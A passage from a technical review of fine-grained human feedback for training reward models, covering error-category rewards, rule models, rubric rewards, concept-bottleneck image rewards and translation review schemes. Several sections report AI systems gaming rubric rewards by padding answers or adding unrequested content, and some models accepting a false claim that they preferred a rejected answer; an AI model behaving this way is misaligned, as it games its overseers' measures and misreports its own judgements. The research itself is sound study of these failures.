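This matters most for methods that treat the stated reason as the only one. If someone picks a robot's route because it appeared on the right of the screen but says it was smoother, Hwang's strict variant is meant to explain the choice by smoothness alone. A developer might welcome this because it keeps the robot from learning to prefer routes on the right. But if the real cause was a near miss with the vase, which the person sensed but didn't put into words, the method will remove that too.

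Wu's experiment shows that a fluent, specific reason is weak evidence that the person who gave it used it to make their judgment. It doesn't show how often ordinary reasons are wrong, because the participants were judging unfamiliar text, about which they may not have had strong opinions, and could no longer see the two answers side by side when they wrote their explanations.

Wang and colleagues' results, however, are some evidence that critiques are related to what makes people prefer one answer to another. Their reward model learned to reproduce the points that people made in their critiques, and it then agreed better with the preferred answers on all seven benchmarks. A reason can be useful even if it isn't what moved that particular person, as long as it describes a standard that people generally apply. The other studies can't settle the question, because Sumers and colleagues told their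 teachers the values of the objects at the start, and Hwang and colleagues generated reasons from a known reward.

Getting the reasons from a language model doesn't remove the problem. Wu told 15 language models from 2024 and 2025 that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, and asked them to elaborate. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six went along with it in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. Some of the models that did well apparently caught the mistake only by rereading the explanation in their first reply. When its first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the mistake in 51.7 per cent of cases, up from 1.5 per cent.

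Wu suggests asking people to state their criteria before they choose. A person who says "I'm looking at damage to the furniture" and then picks a route is less able to invent a reason afterwards. Merker's comparisons used the same order, but when a person concentrates on one feature, their choices reveal little about the others.

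## Training one reward model for each kind of error

With a fixed list of error categories, people know what to look for before they judge an answer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave labellers such a list, trained a reward model for each category and added up the scores. The resulting language model made fewer factual errors and left out less information than one trained on overall preferences. Labelling errors and labelling overall preferences each took about six minutes per question. Later studies also find category scores useful, but in some of them adding up the scores made the results worse.

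### Marking the errors in an answer

The language model answered questions in a few sentences, using Wikipedia passages. Labellers saw the question, the passages, the model's answer and a human-written answer for reference. They highlighted each faulty stretch of text and classified it as irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages or impossible to verify from them. They also marked any sentences in the passages that contained information the answer should have included. Finally, they rewrote the answer to correct every fault.

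Wu and colleagues merged these labels into three categories: relevance errors (irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text), factual errors (claims that the passages contradict or don't support) and completeness errors (missing information). Labellers recorded only one fault per stretch of text, and irrelevance took priority, so a false statement that was also off topic counted only as irrelevant.

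Fifteen people labelled one answer to each of 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions. For 300 of the answers, two people labelled the errors separately. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed about relevance for 83 per cent of sub-sentences (the stretches between commas or semicolons), about facts for 92 per cent of sentences and about completeness for 85 per cent of answers. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Labellers called 75 per cent of answers incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree on completeness 62.5 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues say agreement was higher on every category than on overall preferences, but they give no figure for preferences.

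To collect overall preferences, the same people compared four answers to each question, which makes six pairs. Comparing answers and labeling errors each took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65, so each set of training labels took roughly 285 hours and cost roughly $4,700. This is better evidence about effort than most of the studies described so far, which compared methods on equal numbers of examples. It leaves out the work of designing the categories, which Wu and colleagues say is considerable for each new task.

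### Three reward models and one sum

| Reward model | What it scores | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | each sub-sentence | 7,379 with an error, 8,059 without | 69.6% |
| Facts | each sentence | 1,600 with an error, 3,411 without | 77.8% |
| Completeness | the whole answer | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% |
| Overall preference | the whole answer | 14,981 pairs | 57.2% |

The relevance and factual models are classifiers that output +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error". Only the factual model takes the passages as input.

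The completeness model learned from pairs of answers that a program, rather than a person, had ranked. The program found which passage sentences a labeller's corrected answer had drawn on, then did the same for four new answers from the language model. In each pair, it ranked the answer that overlapped more with the corrected one as more complete.

The overall preference model was right only 57.2 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall judgements are more ambiguous. That is plausible, but the completeness model's task was probably also easier, because a program that applies one formula produces more predictable labels than people do.

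While training the language model, the program computes a reward after each token, which is a word or part of a word:

reward = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × facts + w₃ × completeness − β × log(P / P₀)

Each score enters the sum only at the last token of the text it applies to. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The final term discourages the language model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. P is the probability the model now gives the token, P₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

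In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer's first sentence, that water takes longer to boil, is relevant but false, so its reward is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second, that water boils at a lower temperature, is relevant and true, so its reward is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The whole answer gets another 0.3 for completeness. An overall reward model would give a single number after the last word, −0.35 in this example, and the training algorithm would have to infer which sentence was at fault.

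### Results against overall preferences

Labellers then judged answers to 200 test questions. On completeness, the model trained on category rewards won 39 comparisons (19.5 per cent) with the preference-trained model and lost 19 (9.5 per cent), with the rest tied. On overall quality, it won 61 (30.5 per cent) and lost 49 (24.5 per cent). Chance alone would often produce a gap like the one in overall quality, but the completeness gap is much less likely to be due to chance.

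The reward models' scores show where the two methods differed. The first two columns give the share of text with no predicted error, and the third gives the average completeness score.

| Language model | Relevance | Facts | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Trained on overall preferences | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Trained on category rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

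These scores favour the language model in the last row, because it was trained with the same reward models that produced them. However, human judgements showed a similar pattern. Training on overall preferences made the answers more accurate but less relevant, while training on category rewards improved accuracy further without the loss of relevance.

*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) gives a likely explanation for the loss. When people prefer an answer that is worse in one respect, an overall label pushes the model to get worse in that respect. For example, if labellers often chose a complete but rambling answer over a short one, the language model would learn to ramble.

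### Categories or timing

Unlike ordinary preference training, Wu and colleagues' method divides the reward by category and gives much of it before the answer ends. In a separate experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of timing by using only one category of reward. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, to continue text without becoming toxic, with rewards from Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier.

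One version gave the reward at the end of the text. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity score since the previous sentence. If the score starts at T₀ and is T₁ and T₂ after the first and second sentences, these rewards add up to (T₀ − T₁) + (T₁ − T₂) = T₀ − T₂. The end-of-text reward equals this total apart from a constant, so the versions differ in when the model receives the reward.

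Toxicity, measured as the score of the most toxic of four outputs per prompt and averaged over prompts, was 0.192 before training. It fell to 0.130 with a reward at the end of the text and to 0.081 with a reward after each sentence. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the end-of-text version used a drift penalty three times as strong, which tends to keep toxicity higher. But a weaker penalty usually makes text less fluent, and the version with earlier rewards was more fluent. Timing alone therefore seems to help a good deal.

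Wu and colleagues removed the reward model for one error category at a time and retrained the question-answering model each time. They scored the models on the development questions.

| Reward model removed | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Facts | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
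| Completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

The three reward models had different effects, and each score fell when the language model was trained without the corresponding reward model. The language model copied long stretches of the passages when the relevance reward was missing. Without the factual reward, it answered directly without using the passages and made things up.

This still doesn't show how much of the advantage over preference training came from the categories. Testing that would require training on the three category scores but giving them all at the end of the answer, and Wu and colleagues report no such run. The toxicity experiment suggests that giving rewards earlier in the answer could account for a large part of the advantage.

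### One model that reads the rule

DeepMind had already trained a single shared model on labels for separate faults. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web and had 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". The researchers showed a rater one rule, asked the rater to try to make the chatbot break it, and then asked whether it had. In separate ratings, people chose which of several replies they preferred.

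The rule model takes a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule. To check all the rules, a program runs the same model once per rule.

Sharing one model saves memory and computing time, which matters because Sparrow's reward models started from a language model with 70 billion parameters. A shared model can also reuse much of its computation on a conversation from one rule to the next. In the system of Wu and colleagues, three separate models added only about 1 per cent to training time. Using separate models also let Wu and colleagues score different lengths of text and show the passages only to the models that needed them.

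Sharing may also help when a rule has few labels, because the model can use its knowledge of language to interpret the rule. Glaese and colleagues compared the rule model with a general classifier that learned only whether a conversation broke any rule. They trained both on the same set of about 380 conversations. The rule model had a 0.85 chance of rating a randomly chosen bad conversation as worse than a randomly chosen good one, compared with 0.77 for the general classifier. With half the data, the rule model's score fell to 0.81 and the general classifier's to 0.69.

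So giving the model the rule was worth more than twice as much data. But some of the gain may come from the models' different designs, since the rule model answered "yes" or "no" in words, while the general classifier used a newly added output layer. The test also didn't include 23 separate models, so the main argument for one shared model is that it costs less to run.

Raters also agreed with each other more when they judged specific rules. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule, compared with 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general. For the 0.53 figure, raters checked up to five rules per conversation, which is more work than answering one general question. Sparrow's usual procedure asked about only one rule per conversation.

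When people tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule, they succeeded 8 per cent of the time. The chatbot did better than earlier versions on most rules, but not on those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters from upsetting material. With a single harm score, the score could have improved without anyone seeing the lack of improvement on these five rules.

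Sparrow is also a direct test of separating performance from harm. Training the chatbot on preferences alone made people like its replies much more, but it also broke more rules. Adding the rule scores to the reward reduced the violations, and people still preferred its replies to the original model's. The rule labels evidently contained information about harm that the preferences lacked, possibly because many of the people who gave preferences had never worked with the rules and may have chosen replies that broke them.

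### How the weights decide

The category scores still have to be combined into one reward, and the weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose answer A has three true sentences, two of them off topic, and answer B has two on-topic sentences, one of them false. If each sentence counts as one sub-sentence and completeness is left out, Wu and colleagues' scoring gives these totals.

| Answer | Relevance | Facts | Reward with weights 0.3 and 0.5 | Reward with weights 0.5 and 0.3 |
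|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true but rambling | −1 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| B: brief, half false | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The weights are for relevance and facts, in that order. A leads by three times the difference between the factual weight and the relevance weight, so A wins whenever the factual weight is higher. Both columns use the same labels, which identify the faults, but somebody has to decide how bad a false sentence is compared with an off-topic one.

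The weights also determine how much reward the language model can gain by adding text. With weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factual accuracy, an off-topic but true sentence receives −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so padding an answer slightly increases the reward. If a comma splits the sentence into two off-topic sub-sentences, it receives −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1. This dependence on commas was probably unintended.

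When Wu and colleagues lowered only the weight for relevance, from 0.4 to 0.2, the answers became 46 per cent longer. The share of sentences without a predicted factual error rose from 0.760 to 0.860, but the share of relevant sub-sentences fell from 0.637 to 0.425. Separate reward models are useful because a developer can adjust their weights to get shorter or fuller answers without collecting new labels.

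For the main experiment, the researchers fixed the factual weight at 0.5, tried values from 0 to 0.5 for the other two weights, and picked a combination that let all three rewards rise during training. This method is practical, but it doesn't measure how much users mind each kind of error. A developer could ask people to choose between answers with different mixes of errors and fit the weights to those choices. This would require overall labels again, but probably fewer of them, since there would be only three weights to learn.

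A category's real influence also depends on its gain, and equals the weight the developer sets times that gain. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define gain as the difference between a category's average score when an answer meets the criterion and when it doesn't. If two categories have equal weights but gains of 20 and 5, the first has four times the influence.

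This applies even to scores of +1 and −1. If a classifier is right with probability a, both with and without an error, its gain is 2(2a − 1), compared with 2 for a perfect classifier. The accuracies that Wu and colleagues report would give gains of about 0.8 for relevance and 1.1 for facts. Facts would then count about 2.4 times as much as relevance, instead of the intended 1.7 times.

Fan and colleagues rescaled scores from a language model so that all gains were equal, using the correct labels to measure the gains. The share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, partly because a category with a small gain often has noisy scores, and rescaling magnifies the noise. They got better results by limiting how much any one category could contribute to the difference between two answers.

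### Categories that share their cues

Separate labels don't guarantee that each reward model learns its own category. If the robot routes that damaged something were also the slow ones, the damage model can fit its labels perfectly by measuring speed.

A slow route that causes no damage would be a useful training example, especially when people label errors by category. If the person labels the route only "took too long", the damage model can learn from it that a slow route can be harmless. A single reward model would be trained on the same route as just another bad one.

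Something similar may have happened in the factual model of Wu and colleagues. It often made mistakes on sentences that rephrased the passages instead of copying them, which suggests that it partly treated copied wording as a sign of truth. Rewarding copied wording can conflict with relevance, because the easiest way to copy more is to include material that nobody asked for. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.2 produced answers that drew more on the passages and had higher factual scores. Some of that increase was probably a real gain in accuracy, since copied text is usually accurate. Copying doesn't always raise the factual score, however, because the score fell when the relevance reward was removed.

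Under the labelling rule, labellers didn't check the facts in irrelevant text, so Wu and colleagues left sentences with only a relevance error out of the factual model's training data. The factual model still had to score such sentences when the language model produced them.

Categories can also overlap so much that separating them adds little. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset of human ratings, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94, so one rating accounts for about 89 per cent of the variation in the other. Coherence and verbosity have lower correlations with helpfulness, at 0.50 and 0.06, so they provide much more separate information.

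A high correlation between ratings can reflect accurate labelling, because a wrong answer is seldom helpful. But it can also come from the halo effect, where a good or bad overall impression affects every separate rating. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) separates the two in essay marking by measuring the correlation that remains after a statistical model has accounted for real differences between essays. For one set of essays, the remaining correlation was 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and the median across language models was 0.19. For another set, it was 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans, with a median of 0.37 for the models.

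People who fill in several categories at once may therefore partly repeat the same judgement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows the usual advice to judge each criterion separately. This would take more time with human labellers, since they would have to reread each answer for every category or divide the categories among several people.

When the categories are distinct, scoring them separately can also reveal bad labels. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (2026) reports that a video's label could look unreliable on one quality, such as whether the video matched its description, but reliable on visual quality. A combined score often hid the problem, while separate scores could let a developer discard the doubtful label and keep the others.

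### Separate scores against one overall score

More recent comparisons don't show that category scores should replace overall ones. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model trained on 40,000 overall comparisons with one trained on *HelpSteer2*'s category ratings of 20,000 answers. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, the overall model scored 64.2 and the category model 55.8. The models were trained on different data, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of label alone. But developers often have to choose between many overall comparisons and fewer category ratings, because overall comparisons are easier to collect in large numbers.

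Training one network to predict both the overall score and the category scores gave the best result. Its overall score reached 71.0 on the same test, and the average of its category scores reached 65.4. The category labels therefore helped even when the developer used only the overall score, although the joint model also had more data than either of the others. In one experiment, averaging the scores of separately trained overall and category models worked worse than using the overall model alone, because the category model was weaker.

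Zhang and colleagues support the joint method with a proof that a high overall score guarantees a reasonable average across the categories. The proof assumes that the combined category scores rise with the overall score. The average can still be good when one category has a bad score, which is a serious limitation if that category is a side effect.

Other researchers use a language model as a judge and give it a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring with a rubric. In one, the judge checks each criterion separately and a program computes a weighted sum. In the other, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. The single score did better overall, and the paper describes fixed weights as easier to interpret but potentially brittle. On a set of medical questions, a model trained on single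 scores reached 35.9 per cent when the judge had the rubric and 23.9 per cent when it didn't.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how damaging the sum can be. The researchers trained a small language model to answer medical questions and varied how they turned the same criteria into a reward. They measured coverage (the score on detailed criteria like those used in training) and appropriateness (the score on separate criteria that doctors wrote). A language model scored both.

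| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum over groups of criteria, each group all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With a weighted sum, the model could make up for missing an important point by meeting several easy criteria. When asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text. Changing the weights didn't help, but grouping the criteria did, because meeting an easy criterion then added nothing to the score unless the answer also met the others in its group.

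*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule that sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. If the robot were trained this way, speed could never make up for serious damage. The designer has to decide which criteria are essential, and two routes that both cause serious damage get the same reward even if one is much worse.

The best reward in the table came from a judge that read the categories as instructions and gave one overall score. Appropriateness still ended well below its level before training, and the advantage of this method depended on the subject. In science, giving one score for the whole list recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points that the weighted sum had lost. In creative and other writing tasks, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. The judges in these experiments were language models, so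 the results are weak evidence about whether people would give better labels by filling in separate categories or by reading the list and giving one score.

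## When finer labels gave a worse reward model

Error categories helped Wu and colleagues train a better language model, but a similar idea failed in image generation. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on people's overall ratings of images, and others on those ratings plus labels for up to 12 attributes. The model trained only on overall ratings predicted people's judgements better. In a second experiment, attribute labels helped when the judgement depended on those attributes. All the attribute labels came from AI models, so the study is only indirect evidence about reasons that people give.

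### From attributes to a score

The attribute model scores an image and its prompt (the text the image is supposed to illustrate) in two stages. First, a small neural network estimates the probability that each attribute applies, for example that the image is distorted. Then the model combines these probabilities into one score using a weighted sum.

Suppose "distorted" has a weight of −2 and "shows the objects in the prompt" has a weight of 3. An image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for these labels scores −2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 = −1.2. The model converts this score into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or 23 per cent, that people consider the image good. A developer can see that the distortion took 1.8 points off the score.

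This design is called a concept bottleneck model because the second stage receives only the attribute scores. Two images with the same attribute scores get the same overall score, even if one has hideous colours and no attribute covers colour. The overall model has no such bottleneck because it predicts the overall score directly from the image and prompt.

Collins and colleagues trained the two stages separately, so the first stage learned only to score the attributes. Training the stages together can hide that the list of attributes is incomplete. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the scores for the listed attributes can then carry the missing information, which keeps the predictions accurate but makes the scores misleading. When training makes each score reflect only its own attribute, accuracy falls.

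### Twelve attributes and one rating

The ratings came from *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Nine people rated about 5,000 images from 1 to 4. Three judged each image as a phone background, three as a T-shirt graphic and three as an illustration for a presentation. Collins and colleagues averaged the nine ratings and used a cut-off to divide the images into good and bad.

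To get the attributes, the researchers asked PaLI, a Google model that answers questions about images, whether each image was distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing or funny. A second system, VQ², turned each prompt into questions such as "is the dog green?" and checked them against the image. This gave four more attributes, which recorded whether the image matched the prompt's objects, descriptions, actions and relations.

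Both kinds of reward model learned from the same overall ratings, and the attribute models also learned from the attribute labels. Even so, the attribute models were worse at telling good images from bad ones among images they hadn't seen. Adding the four prompt attributes to the eight image attributes helped, and the second stage gave the prompt attributes most of the weight, but the overall model still did better.

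The model trained on overall ratings was also cheaper under the researchers' assumption that every label costs the same, since 12 attribute labels for one image would cost as much as overall ratings for 12 images. It also performed better when both models had the same number of images, so cheaper attribute labels would narrow the cost gap without changing which model was better.

### Which model's images people preferred

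The purpose of predicting old ratings is to get better images, so Collins and colleagues generated new images and scored them with both reward models. They picked 194 pairs on which the models strongly disagreed, where the overall model scored one image highly and the 12-attribute model scored the other highly. Three people judged each pair.

They chose the overall model's image in 25.6 per cent of votes (about 149) and the attribute model's in 24.9 per cent (about 145), and were unsure in the other 49.5 per cent. The overall model's lead in the first test evidently didn't carry over to these images, although with so few decided votes, either model could still have a modest advantage.

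### When the true attributes are known

The first experiment couldn't show whether the attributes were the right ones, because nobody knew what the nine raters had cared about. Collins and colleagues therefore replaced the human ratings with a rule of their own. The rule used PaLI's answers to check, in order, whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic, and labelled the image good or bad.

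A model that learned these three attributes predicted the rule's verdicts better than one that learned only from the verdicts. Adding the remaining image attributes made little difference. When the researchers gave the model only attributes that the rule didn't use, its accuracy fell well below that of the model with no attributes.

The good result is close to a best case. The same PaLI answers served as the training labels and as the inputs to the rule, so the labels had no errors and the list of attributes was complete. Even then, the predictions weren't perfect. The researchers suspect the numerical summaries of the images left out some relevant detail.

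### A list that omits the damage

The steep drop matters for anyone who writes a menu of reasons. Suppose a person has judged 100 robot routes and disapproved of exactly the 50 that dirtied a rug. Of those 50 routes, 40 were slow, compared with 10 of the 50 clean routes. The menu includes "too slow" but has no entry for damage, and the reward model has to base its score on the menu.

At best, it can predict disapproval for 80 per cent of slow routes and 20 per cent of fast ones. If it treats every slow route as bad, it's right about 80 of the 100 routes. But when the robot has to choose between a slow, clean route and a fast, dirty one, it will take the fast one and drive over the rug. A model that learned from disapprovals without reasons and had a measurement of dirt could have fitted all 100 judgements. An incomplete menu of reasons can therefore produce a worse reward model than no menu,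 if the score can depend only on the reasons listed.

Similarly, when the true attributes were missing in the second experiment, the attribute model put its weight on related ones, such as "captivating" instead of "visually compelling". Those two are close enough in meaning that the substitution is fairly harmless, but slowness is a poor substitute for damage.

One protection is to keep an overall score alongside the list. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) takes its overall score from a preference model trained on about five million human votes. It adds a checklist of each prompt's requirements and, later, a penalty for unrequested content. The table shows how often a Gemini model preferred the trained image generator's output to the original's.

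| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Checklist only | 36.6% |
| Overall preference only | 50.7% |
| Overall preference and checklist | 58.9% |
| Both, with the penalty on every prompt | 60.5% |
| Both, with the penalty only on strict prompts | 64.2% |

Before the researchers added the penalty, the generator inserted extra objects to make the requested ones easier to recognise. One prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. These additions were much like a side effect, and the overall preference score hadn't prevented them. The penalty's benefit is less certain than it appears from the table. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the win rate on strict prompts was 55.7 per cent without the penalty and only 56.2 per cent with it.

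It is difficult to write a complete list of criteria in advance. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined the criteria for 500 prompts and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 8.6 per cent on things it should avoid or get right. A language model trained on such criteria gave answers that were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. AI judges given the list preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent.

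A menu of reasons should therefore probably include "something else", with space for a short explanation. If many people choose it, the developer at least learns that an entry is missing. Ban and colleagues looked for missing entries after training by examining 205 images that had lost to the original generator's images. They found two recurring faults, garbled text and a drift towards photographic realism, and wrote a check to detect each one.

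### How long the questions took

Collins and colleagues timed people's answers in the follow-up with 194 pairs. Besides the overall question, they asked people to compare the images in each pair on each of the eight attributes, including distortion and brightness.

| Question | Average time | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 52.7 s | 49.5% |
| Distorted | 56.1 s | 31.3% |
| Chaotic | 24.1 s | 73.9% |
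| Captivating | 20.2 s | 62.5% |
| Photorealistic | 19.4 s | 37.5% |
| Disturbing | 19.2 s | 83.2% |
| Bright | 18.4 s | 43.6% |
| Visually compelling | 16.2 s | 63.6% |
| Funny | 12.8 s | 98.6% |

The times for the eight attribute questions add up to about 186 seconds, 3.5 times as long as the overall question took. They come from the evaluation, in which people compared two images. People never labelled the training images for attributes. Each attribute was also a separate task, so someone who answered all eight questions about a pair in one sitting would probably need less time, because they would have to study the images only once.

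People almost never had an opinion on which image was funnier, so even the 12.8 seconds spent on that question were mostly wasted. The three attributes in the researchers' rule would take about 60 seconds together, not much longer than the overall question, so choosing a few relevant attributes could save most of the extra time.

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested a two-stage reward model for text that selected the attribute labels likely to be most informative. It learned the attributes faster than a model given randomly chosen labels, but predicted overall preferences about equally well. The labels again came from an AI model.

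Asking for reasons can add much less time when the overall judgement already requires close attention. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that people took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers and 455 seconds when they also marked what they liked and disliked in each, an increase of 9 per cent.

### Labels that no person gave

Collins and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the failure in their first experiment. The averaged human ratings may have been a poor target, the AI's attribute labels may not have matched human judgement, the two-stage model may have been too simple, or detailed labels may have contained no extra useful information.

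The AI labels are the most serious problem for any conclusion about human feedback. PaLI may have called an image distorted when people wouldn't have, or missed distortions that bothered them. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with expert ones on three image datasets and found that the two can differ considerably. It also found that a model can make correct final predictions from poor attributes, so good overall accuracy wouldn't have shown that PaLI's labels were right.

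Even a perfectly accurate label such as "This image is bright" only describes the image, and doesn't mean that anyone disliked it for being bright. The second stage had to estimate from the ratings how much brightness mattered, which is the same attribution problem that disapproval without a stated reason leaves. Basu's drivers, by contrast, named the feature that had decided their choice. The experiment therefore shows that AI-generated descriptions can make a reward model worse when every judgement has to pass through them, but not that a person's own reasons would do the same.

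Averaging the ratings probably contributed too. One hedgehog image received ratings of 1, 3 and 2 as a phone background, and 4, 3 and 3 as a T-shirt graphic. Averaging hides such differences, which could particularly harm an attribute model. If photorealism makes an image better for a presentation and worse for a T-shirt, its effects partly cancel and its weight ends up near zero. Dutta and colleagues also found only modest agreement within each use, from 0.35 for phone backgrounds to 0.45 for T-shirts, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

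The two-stage design alone is a less convincing explanation, because it worked in the second experiment and has also worked with human labels. In *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), trained annotators answered up to 61 yes-or-no questions about each of 48,000 images, with about 89 per cent consistency. A model learned to answer the questions, and a weighted sum turned its answers into a score. On one standard test, this score predicted which image people preferred 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 79.8 and 83.3 per cent for two models trained on overall choices. Accuracy rose as the researchers added questions.

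That comparison doesn't isolate the value of human attribute labels, since the models also differed in their training data and underlying networks. A fairer test could use the images from Collins and colleagues, because Dutta's nine raters had also written down the reasons for their ratings. For an image of a T-shirt that was supposed to read "Carpe Diem", one rater gave a 2 because the image was distorted, and another gave a 1 because the words were missing. Training one reward model on the ratings alone and another on the ratings with these explanations would show whether the raters' own reasons help where PaLI's descriptions didn't.

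## What naming the error category costs in translation review

Translation reviewers have used two similar schemes, one with error categories and one without, so researchers can measure the effect of naming a category. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that reviewers who didn't name a category were 32 per cent faster and agreed better on most measures. These times were measured on people at work, while the robot simulations used assumed figures. But different people used the two schemes. Reviewers also often disagree about which category an error belongs to.

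### Two ways to mark a bad translation

The scheme with categories is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. The reviewer highlights each faulty stretch of text (a span), picks a category such as "mistranslation" or "punctuation", and marks the error as minor or major. A program then calculates a score:

score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

A translation with two major errors and one minor error therefore scores −11.

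In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the reviewer highlights errors and marks their severity in the same way, but doesn't name a category. The reviewer then scores the whole segment, usually a sentence or a paragraph, from 0 to 100. In one example, the German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used a verb for putting something in, not for going in. The reviewer highlighted the error and gave the translation 70. An MQM reviewer would also have had to label the error a mistranslation.

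Choosing an error category can be hard. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) counts 8 categories and 36 subcategories in the core version of MQM, and about 200 subcategories in the full version. Some overlap, such as "Date format" and "Date/time", while some common faults, such as needless repetition in Russian, have no entry. The paper's own scheme has ten named categories plus "Other".

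### Time and agreement with and without categories

Kocmi and colleagues had people review English-to-German translations, with 207 segments each from 12 systems and one human translator. Ten professionals with MQM experience named error categories. Two other groups, 8 bilingual speakers and 10 translators, used ESA. The researchers also replaced part of some translations with random words to check whether reviewers were paying attention.

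| Measure | With categories (MQM) | Without categories (ESA) |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment, average of reviewers' medians | 49 s | 34 s |
| Time per segment, median of all reviews | 38 s | 29 s |
| Correlation between different reviewers' scores | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between a reviewer's own scores two months apart | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Planted errors that reviewers highlighted | 76% | 56% |

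The 32 per cent saving comes from the first row, and the second row gives 23 per cent. By the same figures, adding categories makes reviewing take 44 per cent longer in the first row and 31 per cent longer in the second.

Agreement was generally higher without categories, but MQM reviewers were more consistent with their own earlier reviews when the comparison used only how each reviewer ranked the segments (0.207 against 0.149). They also highlighted more of the planted errors. ESA reviewers can lower the final score without highlighting anything, which is fine for ranking translation systems but less useful for finding out what was wrong.

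Several other differences make it hard to attribute the results to the category alone. The MQM reviewers had special training and earned twice the hourly wage. The final score in ESA takes some time, so dropping the category without adding a score might save more than 32 per cent. The MQM reviewers marked 0.53 errors per segment, the bilingual speakers 0.45 and the translators 1.00.

The comparison of agreement between MQM reviewers is the least reliable. Kocmi and colleagues compared their MQM group with reviewers from an earlier campaign, who had used another interface, seen the translations in a different order and marked 3.37 errors per segment. The two ESA groups worked under much more similar conditions.

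The wage difference affects the budget more than the time difference does. At twice the pay and 49 seconds instead of 34, an MQM review costs about 2.9 times as much as an ESA review. A developer with a short, simple list of categories might not need specialists and would then avoid most of the extra cost.

The choice of reviewers can also affect review time more than the choice of scheme does. Popov and colleagues had carefully selected reviewers use ESA, and they took a median of 2.46 minutes per segment and found 3.34 errors on average. Reviewers in a public evaluation campaign had used the same scheme on the same material, but took 34 seconds and found 0.65 errors. Professional translators using the scheme with ten categories took 6.31 minutes and found 4.66 errors. An extra 15 seconds for naming categories is small compared with these differences.

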